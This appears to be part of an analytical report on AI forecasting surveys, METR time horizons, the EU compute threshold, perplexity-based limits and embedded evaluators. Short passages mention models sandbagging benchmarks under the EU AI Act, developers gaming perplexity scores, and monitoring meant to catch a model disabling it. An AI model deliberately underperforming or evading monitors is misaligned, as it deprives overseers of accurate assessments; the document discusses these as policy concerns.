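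The trials are also becoming less reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back work they expected AI to speed up, so the raw results probably understate the benefit. Many now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR is therefore exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' records.

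## Surveys and forecasting platforms: who is asked and who answers

Published figures for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and for the year in which machines will match people at everything, all summarize opinions, because no benchmark can measure either. They therefore depend on whose opinions the publisher collected and on the exact question. The best-known figure, a 5% chance of human extinction, comes from AI Impacts.

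### How AI Impacts got its 5%

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% (2,778 people) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported their answers three months later.

For the extinction figures, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question, and respondents answered with a probability. It also had everyone divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

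| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

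The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. A journalist could truthfully report either 5% or 16% from the first row.

The usual summary, "a 5% chance of extinction", also leaves out half of the question. The question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, so a respondent who feared only that would have included it in their estimate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace answers critics of the survey and concedes that literal extinction may make up only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

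The median in the second row is twice that in the first, which is inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The two groups were random samples of the same people, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1% of the time. A few extra words in the question apparently made the danger easier to imagine, so the 5% is a rough measure even of what the respondents believe.

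The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". On the same page, AI Impacts defends early release on the grounds that survey results "are much more interesting sooner than later", a reason that also supports publishing the 2024 results.

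### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

Deriving a date from survey answers takes more processing than deriving a probability. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

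AI Impacts' headline date is the year when researchers' average probability of human-level AI reaches 50%, which need not be the typical researcher's own best guess. If five researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 95, 90, 40, 15 and 10%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2047, even though three of the five think it will probably take longer.

The wording made a much bigger difference. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer was 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answer was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys.

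Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expected the automation of all occupations to come later than the automation of all tasks. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs, such as a surgeon's manual work, may well make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have been guessing when society would adopt the machines, although AI Impacts told them to consider only what was feasible.

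Even the question about tasks produced two answers, depending on its wording. Half of the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years. The other half estimated years for fixed probabilities, and their combined answer was 17 years. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Its practice of asking the same question in several ways is a strength, since a publisher that used only one wording would have reported a single number without discovering the discrepancy.

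### The researchers who didn't reply

The response rate was 15%, so the respondents could differ a lot from the rest of the field. In the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be half, and any larger difference would push the median below 5%. Even if they were three times as likely to reply, almost a third of the field would still hold that view. Response bias could therefore easily change the median, but it would have to be much larger to overturn the finding that many AI researchers take the risk seriously.

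AI Impacts tried to limit bias in who responded by paying respondents $50 each, sending many reminders, and describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Only about one in ten respondents had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about them little or not at all gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so activists can't be responsible for the result. This comparison is less informative about researchers who ignored the invitation because they consider all such forecasts worthless.

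Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate probably made the published figures slightly too reassuring.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey, run in 2019 by a team led by Baobao Zhang, a co-author of AI Impacts' 2016 study. About a fifth of the 2,652 researchers contacted took part, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% instead of 5%. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. That may matter because *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25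 leading researchers, reports that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the big AI companies.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the extinction question and links the survey to effective altruism. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

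An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) at the Forecasting Research Institute provides stronger evidence on framing. They gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. Grace responds that only one study has found this effect, and that a person who means one in a million would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. The second point seems right, and researchers who had thought harder about the subject gave higher numbers. But nobody has tried the "1 in X" question with these examples on AI researchers, and AI Impacts could easily give it to a random tenth of its next sample.

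The survey's funding came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds METR and Epoch AI, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace argues that funding for such work is easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to introduce it. This is a good reply to a charge of rigging, but it doesn't address the milder worry that donors who care about extinction fund surveys about it. In the same survey, 86% of respondents considered AI-made false information a substantial or extreme concern, but people quote that figure far less often than the results on extinction.

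### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone answer. On a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability distribution. Under its published rule, Metaculus keeps everyone's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest (n = 1) to newest, and averages them with weights proportional to

e^√n

With 100 forecasters, the ten who forecast most recently have about 43% of the total weight. The estimate therefore responds quickly to news, but after a striking model release it mostly reflects the people who were interested enough to log in that week.

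The question about the first general AI resolves only when a single system meets four conditions, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The system must pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), show robotic skills, and score highly on MMLU and on a programming benchmark called APPS. The date therefore depends on whichever condition is met last, which is probably robotics. AI could do most office work years before then. According to the wiki, a system could also meet all four conditions and still be unable to hold down a job.

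The wiki gives a median of mid-2030, with half of the probability between 2026 and 2039. Grace and colleagues record how the Metaculus median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Such dates describe a different event from AI Impacts' 2047 and come from a very different group of people, though the two are often compared. People who expect AI to change everything soon are presumably more likely to spend time forecasting it. Metaculus rewards accuracy, which should make them more careful, but nobody can receive the reward for this question for years.

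Open Philanthropy has given large grants to Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, so all three publishers of opinion-based numbers have shared a major donor.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month in a project called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the project, which compares experts with the general public and with superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. A fixed panel measures changes in opinion better than a series of separate surveys, since a shift can't come from inviting different people.

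The institute chose the experts, and it uses the word "expert" broadly. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were staff at policy think tanks. The comparison groups were 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's eighth survey wave, from April and May 2026, included a question on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

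The 2050 date is conditional. Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and the median was 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that this happens. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. Experts also put a quarter of the conditional probability after 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The date is also for the panel's agreement, which could come years after AGI itself. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 and ten years of argument about whether it counts should answer 2045.

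An earlier question about votes led to a public correction. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. It first reported the answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised the question's framing. A predicted share equals a probability only if the panel will be unanimous. Someone certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" would also answer 23%, while giving almost no chance that most of the panel will see rapid progress. The institute has since reworded its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. People who expect something outside all three descriptions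 still have to pick the nearest one.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about the fifth wave, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. It argues that the institute's blog post called the superforecasters "bullish" when the full report was far more cautious. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but anyone can check the post against the report.

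In the institute's 2022 study, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Both are below AI Impacts' 5%, but the institute's questions covered only extinction. Since the superforecasters had the better record on short-range questions, the eightfold gap between the groups could mean that AI experts exaggerate the risk. Alternatively, skill at predicting elections may be of little use for predicting an event without precedent. No track record can settle this, because no one would be left to score the forecasts if extinction occurred.

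### What independent surveys find

Results from other pollsters show how much the answers depend on the sample. In the institute's eighth wave, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 56% of experts and 17% of American adults did. The expert figures nearly match, but the public figures are 25 points apart. The surveys differed in their answer options and dates, but they also sampled different kinds of people. Most of the institute's public group had taken part in its earlier research, and weighting by age or education can't correct for their being more interested in AI than the average American.

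Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can differ by decades depending on which experts are asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. In the same year, the institute's panel gave 2050. A claim about when experts expect AGI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which experts and which definition of AGI.

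Researchers' opinions on the speed of AI development have probably shifted more than their estimates of extinction risk. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them more optimistic, and 38% preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The questions differ too much to measure the change by comparing these figures, since a researcher can be more optimistic about slower progress without wanting anyone to enforce it.

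Public polls suggest the same. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in wording may account for much of the range. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a majority held this view in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre with no stake in AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* adds that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The 22-point range is modest beside the 69-year gap between AI Impacts' two dates, perhaps because people find it easier to say how they feel about AI than to predict when it will arrive.

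National statistics offices mostly ask whether businesses use AI, so their surveys can't confirm or contradict any of these forecasts.

### Were the forecasts too slow?

Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected the hardest mathematics to take AI the longest of the survey's 39 tasks. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, or by about 2050. Grace and colleagues also note that judgements about mathematics can go out of date quickly. In April 2024 the Stanford AI Index reported that AI trailed people in competition-level mathematics, and three months later Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

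Such distant dates are a poor test of the survey as a whole, and forecasts with near deadlines are a better one. By late 2026, a forecast of 2050 can be shown to be too late if the event has already happened, but it can't yet be shown to be too early.

Most of those forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In April 2026 the institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's test would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's 80% horizons are unreliable, but they were what the forecasters were trying to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* likewise found that benchmark scores had outpaced most of its forecasters' near-term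 expectations.

A less representative group made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey open to anyone and designed to track something close to the worldview of the *AI 2027* scenario. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most participants expected human-level AI soon. Their self-selection would make a survey of researchers' views unreliable, but it may have helped here, because people who follow AI closely enough to volunteer forecasts also know how fast benchmark scores have been rising.

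Researchers' forecasts have not always been too cautious. Grace and colleagues could compare 2016 and 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks, and researchers had moved 15 of them to later dates. The forecasts that proved too slow on METR's test and on benchmarks mostly concern programming, where a computer can check the answer. The 2023 respondents also expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new house, and programming scores can't be used to show that this forecast was wrong.

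## Reliance: how governments use the numbers

A wrong forecast or time horizon does more harm if a government acts on it, but a number can appear in dozens of official documents without changing any decision. Officials may merely cite a number, let it inform a choice, or choose differently than they would have without it. Strictly speaking, they rely on it only in the third case.

A reader can prove a citation from the document alone. Showing that a number informed a choice requires some sign that the decision-makers weighed it, such as meeting minutes or an impact assessment whose argument uses it. Showing reliance also requires a reason to think they would have decided differently without the number. The best evidence is a rule with a threshold, because the measurement then determines the outcome. A draft that changed when the number changed would also be sufficient evidence.

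A published plan can look the same whether the government relied on a number or only cited it. Suppose a ministry publishes a plan to spend £100 million on AI safety, with METR's chart on the first page. If the treasury refused the money until it saw the chart, the government relied on METR. But the minister might have agreed the budget in March and an adviser added the chart in May, in which case the government only cited it.

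Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of which publishers governments cite or which decisions depended on their figures. The evidence consists of individual cases, which are not a random sample because people mostly investigate cases that involve a famous number.

### From citations to decisions

The table gives the strongest description that the public evidence supports for each case.

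| Case | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Cites METR's time horizon |
| National strategies that quote the Stanford AI Index | A citation, unless officials can point to a choice it affected |
| UK AI Security Institute's time horizons for hacking | METR's method informed the choice of measure |
| Work that the UK and the EU commissioned from Epoch AI | Probably informed officials, with no known decision resting on it |
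| British committee's request for METR's unredacted report | Depended on METR's report, but not on its headline figure |
| US House hearing on the AI Action Plan, January 2026 | Could inform a law, but no publisher testified |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Legal duties depend on the developer's own count, and Epoch AI's part in setting the threshold is unproven |

A panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report for more than thirty governments. The report cites METR's results as part of a summary of research, and by design it does not recommend policies. A count of its references would show which publishers the panel reads, if republished charts were traced to their original source, but not what ministers did after receiving the report.

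The same is largely true of strategies that quote the AI Index. A government can use a figure on investment or skills to argue that its country is ahead and must stay there, or that it is behind and must catch up. Both arguments support spending money on AI, so a different figure would probably rarely have led to a different strategy.

The UK's AI Security Institute made its own measurements of time horizons for hacking tasks, using a method that METR had made famous. METR's work very probably influenced the choice of method, but the institute's results would stand even if METR's were wrong. Britain's science department and the EU's AI Office have both paid Epoch AI for work. Departments usually intend to read the research they buy, but a client list doesn't show how they used it.

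The clearest British case of reliance is a small one. Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment, a request he could only make because METR had written one. But the request depended on the redactions and hardly at all on the estimate that progress had doubled, so Byrne would have had the same reason to write if METR had put the factor at 1.3.

There is less evidence of such reliance in the United States. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a hearing on President Trump's AI strategy, states that the hearing was meant to inform future legislation. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Evaluators do sometimes appear before Congress. The head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has testified in the Senate about misaligned AI, though this does not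 show whether the testimony changed any votes.

In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on the review of advanced models because he disliked the text. He explained that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026), so his stated reason wasn't a measurement of risk. He later signed an order without a ceremony. Leaderboards may have contributed to his belief that America was ahead, but nobody has shown that they did.

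### The European threshold and its origin

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test a model for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary sums that computers perform. A common approximation is

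operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer has to notify the European Commission.

This is reliance in the strict sense, because the count changes what the developer must do. But developers calculate the count from their own records, so the Commission needs outside estimates mainly to identify a developer that doesn't report its count.

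Article 51 of the Act gives the threshold, and recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble, describes an initial threshold that should change with the technology. Neither credits anyone for the figure, so the text doesn't support the common claim that it came from Epoch AI, which is known for estimating the computing used to train major models.

Still, there is circumstantial evidence that Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute may have informed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission said that the threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, and the best-known outside estimate was Epoch's, at about 2 × 10²⁵. If officials used that estimate and wanted a threshold that GPT-4 would cross, the estimate mattered a good deal, because a figure of 9 × 10²⁴ would have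 left GPT-4 out. But OpenAI may have told officials the figure privately, or they may have picked a round number that was a tenth of the 10²⁶ in an American executive order of that October. It would take the negotiators' notes or emails to settle this.

Any threshold in operations also goes out of date as developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing. If the computing needed falls by two thirds a year, a developer in 2026 needs only about 10²⁴ operations to match a 2024 model that took 10²⁵. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission change the threshold or classify a model that falls below it by weighing seven criteria in Annex XIII, including the model's benchmark results.

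### Benchmarks in the law

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks appear in several other parts of the Act. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, but write in their own name. They expect benchmarks to help determine whether high-risk systems meet the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also gives its scientific panel and its board of national representatives a role in developing benchmarks.

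Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorted the complaints into nine groups, two of which matter especially to a regulator. Many of the complaints are familiar, such as poor documentation, contaminated data and tests that don't measure what their names suggest.

The first is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A developer wants a high score when advertising a product but may want a low one under the Act, because a high score can bring inspections and paperwork. Most benchmark checks are designed to find inflated scores and would not detect sandbagging.

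Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a company can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing". A regulator who sees the safety score rise could therefore mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need the same scrutiny for transparency and fairness as the models. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further, objecting that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test" and arguing for governing through inquiry. An inquiry is harder to game, but it is slow, and companies can't use it to determine in advance whether the law applies to them. A count of operations serves that purpose fairly well.

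Article 51 refers to benchmarks in general and names no publisher, which leaves much of the power with whoever picks the tests. If the AI Office chose a capability index from one of its contractors, a headline number could gain legal force without any change to the Act. There is no sign that it has done so.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

A proposal of 22 November 2026 would make a number decisive from the start. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The calculation begins with the loss, L, the average surprise per token:

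L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

perplexity = e^L

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.70 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI published its results on a sample of its own code, going back to GPT-3.5.

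Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

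Perplexity has an advantage over the European threshold, which counts training operations. A better training method that needs no extra operations leaves that count unchanged but lowers the loss, and therefore perplexity. In a post collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee speaking personally called perplexity much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. METR's Ajeya Cotra called it a natural metric to track and to build limits around.

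The first problem is that loss is measured per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Spreading the same total surprise over more tokens lowers the loss per token. If one company's method produced just 3% more tokens, a loss of 0.70 would become 0.68, and the model would cross Pachocki's whole window without predicting any better. With 30% more tokens, the loss would be 0.54.

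A naive limit would therefore stop Anthropic before OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for and that nobody had made a specific proposal yet. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since dividing by characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem. Davidmanheim's complaint is more about manners, that someone who wants a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

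The window is also narrow for such a new measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of its curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz, whose blog collects these reactions, thinks this is unlikely but possible.

A harder problem is that perplexity leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

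OpenAI's own history supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost three years apart and had nearly the same pretraining loss, while the larger GPT-4.5, released between them, did better. Suppose the industry had adopted a limit in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score. It would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through GPT-5.2, which was far better at reasoning. Almost everything that OpenAI gained from 2023 to late 2025 would have been legal. (One caution is that the company changed its way of cutting text into tokens during this period, and the chart may not correct for that.)

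Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, two years under a limit would bring about as much progress as one year without. Ivanov is unsure that it does hold, and treats this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve. The slowdown could well be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put the money into everything else. This argument about replacing the headline numbers also relies on one of them, Epoch AI's index, so any faults in the index affect the estimate.

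A developer near the limit wants a worse perplexity score, so the risk is again sandbagging. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a company could surely raise its perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about, and prefers limits on computing power. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging the score on a known set of texts would be trivial, but considers most other measures easier to game. Secret test texts and an outsider watching the training would both help, but a company reporting on itself has neither.

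The practical meaning of any given score is also unclear. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. A government that adopted a limit of 0.68 on that scale would not know what it was forbidding. A time horizon has its faults, but it at least gives officials a rough description of the work a model can do.

No government appears to have adopted perplexity for anything. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connects perplexity to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed in September. The companies promised to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The accord creates no legal requirements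 for now, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### An official role for evaluators

The accord's four layers of control are internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. As Mascellino describes them, none depends on a capability score. So the one document that a president and most of the leading developers have signed gives evaluators a role without relying on their numbers.

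It resembles the proposal for embedded evaluators in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published earlier that month. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess both training and finished models. Anthropic has since taken on the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR, and was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

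*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Such a law would answer part of SE Gyges's objection to embedding METR at Anthropic, because it could stop a company from dismissing its evaluators. It could not by itself give METR more staff or reduce METR's personal ties to people at the company.

Under another of the principles, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Somebody would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and the obvious measure is a capability index or a time horizon. Whether the wait applied would then depend on that measure. If its confidence intervals were as wide as METR's, a company and a regulator could cite the same estimate and reach opposite conclusions.

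Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate safety without a universal scale. A developer would make a specific safety claim, such as that its monitoring would catch a model trying to disable that monitoring. Evaluators would then try to verify or refute the claim from the evidence and publish their findings. Apollo Research also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Reliance on evaluators therefore depends on that influence, and so far nobody outside the companies can say whether a finding has delayed a model.

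Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic hopes these figures will give governments a better view, and expects embedded evaluators to monitor them. They could be more useful to an official than a benchmark score because they describe what is happening inside a company. But a government that used them would depend on the company for the definitions as well as the data.

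Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any industry self-regulation and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it proposes to slow. The obvious alternative is a government evaluator, but the American one also has an independence problem. Its staff have been asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries more about timing. Nobody has worked out what pacing AI would mean in practice, and Leicht expects policymakers who suddenly want it to adopt a flawed version. I suspect this is the most likely way for a headline number to become law. In an emergency, officials will use whichever measure already exists and has a chart, and they won't have months to study its confidence intervals.

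### Who acts on the numbers now

Some people close to the work think officials have barely noticed the numbers. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has said she wants to dispel the idea that experts must be on top of the danger and would be warning everyone. The public record fits this view fairly well, since it contains citations, some commissioned research and one borrowed method, but no major decision that anyone can trace to a publisher's figure. The record is weak evidence, though, because governments don't publish most of their briefings, and an official who changed her mind after seeing METR's chart might never say so publicly.

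Investors have relied on the numbers more openly than governments. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. They extrapolated METR's seven-month doubling time to forecast agents that could reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. METR's data can't support a forecast that far ahead, and its chart shows the length of tasks that agents complete 50% of the time, which most people wouldn't call reliable.

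The LessWrong essayist who wrote one of METR's tasks, and is now less proud of it, argues that if the chart mainly persuades investors to put more money into AI, METR may be increasing the danger it exists to reduce. The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which chip companies came to treat as a schedule they had to keep.

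Claims about influence on investors should meet the same standard of proof as claims about influence on governments. Sequoia's post shows that the chart informed an argument for investing, but not that the firm would have invested less without it. Venture capitalists were investing heavily in AI well before March 2025. A commenter on the essay adds that the models on METR's first chart were following the trend before anyone had drawn it, so the chart can't have influenced them. The worry about who benefits is reasonable, but the claim that METR sped up AI is no better documented than the claim that Epoch AI set Europe's threshold.

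The essayist accepts that the best counterargument is that governments learn from the chart too. The essayist's one example is an article by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that was trying to persuade governments.

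## Public and competing sources of the same numbers

Governments can get figures on AI from sources other than METR and Epoch AI by testing models themselves, paying a second team to repeat a private measurement, or requiring developers to give several evaluators access to their models. The table compares six arrangements, some in use and some only proposed, by how far each would fix the problems with private publishers.

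| Arrangement | Concentration | Conflict of interest | Selective reporting | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Helps | Replaces a commercial interest with a political one | Little help so far | Helps in part |
| OECD indicators | Help slightly | Help | No help | Little help |
| Funded replication | Helps slightly | Helps if no developer pays | Helps with released models | Helps if the team collects new data |
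| Open task data | No help | No help | Helps in part | Helps outsiders find errors, but models may train on the tasks |
| Sealed tests, which hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester | No help | Help in part | No help | No help |
| Several evaluators per developer | Helps | Helps if the developer can't choose them | Helps if each can publish | Helps if their methods differ |

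### Government testing

A government can reduce concentration if it spends enough to run its own tests, as Britain does. DSIT, the British science department, gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year until 2029/30. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, about three times METR's whole workforce.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 systems. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

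These are AISI's own tests, but it also borrowed from private publishers, so government testing only partly helps with shared error. AISI adopted METR's method for its hacking tasks, but it asked experts how long the tasks would take instead of timing people, so its human times may be less reliable than METR's. It estimated that open-source models were four to eight months behind closed ones, taking the lower figure from Artificial Analysis' index and the higher from METR's tasks. It also used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for a chart on persuasion.

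In 2026 AISI made its own measurement of the gap, using only hacking tasks, and found that two recent open models were four to seven months behind. This supports the borrowed range.

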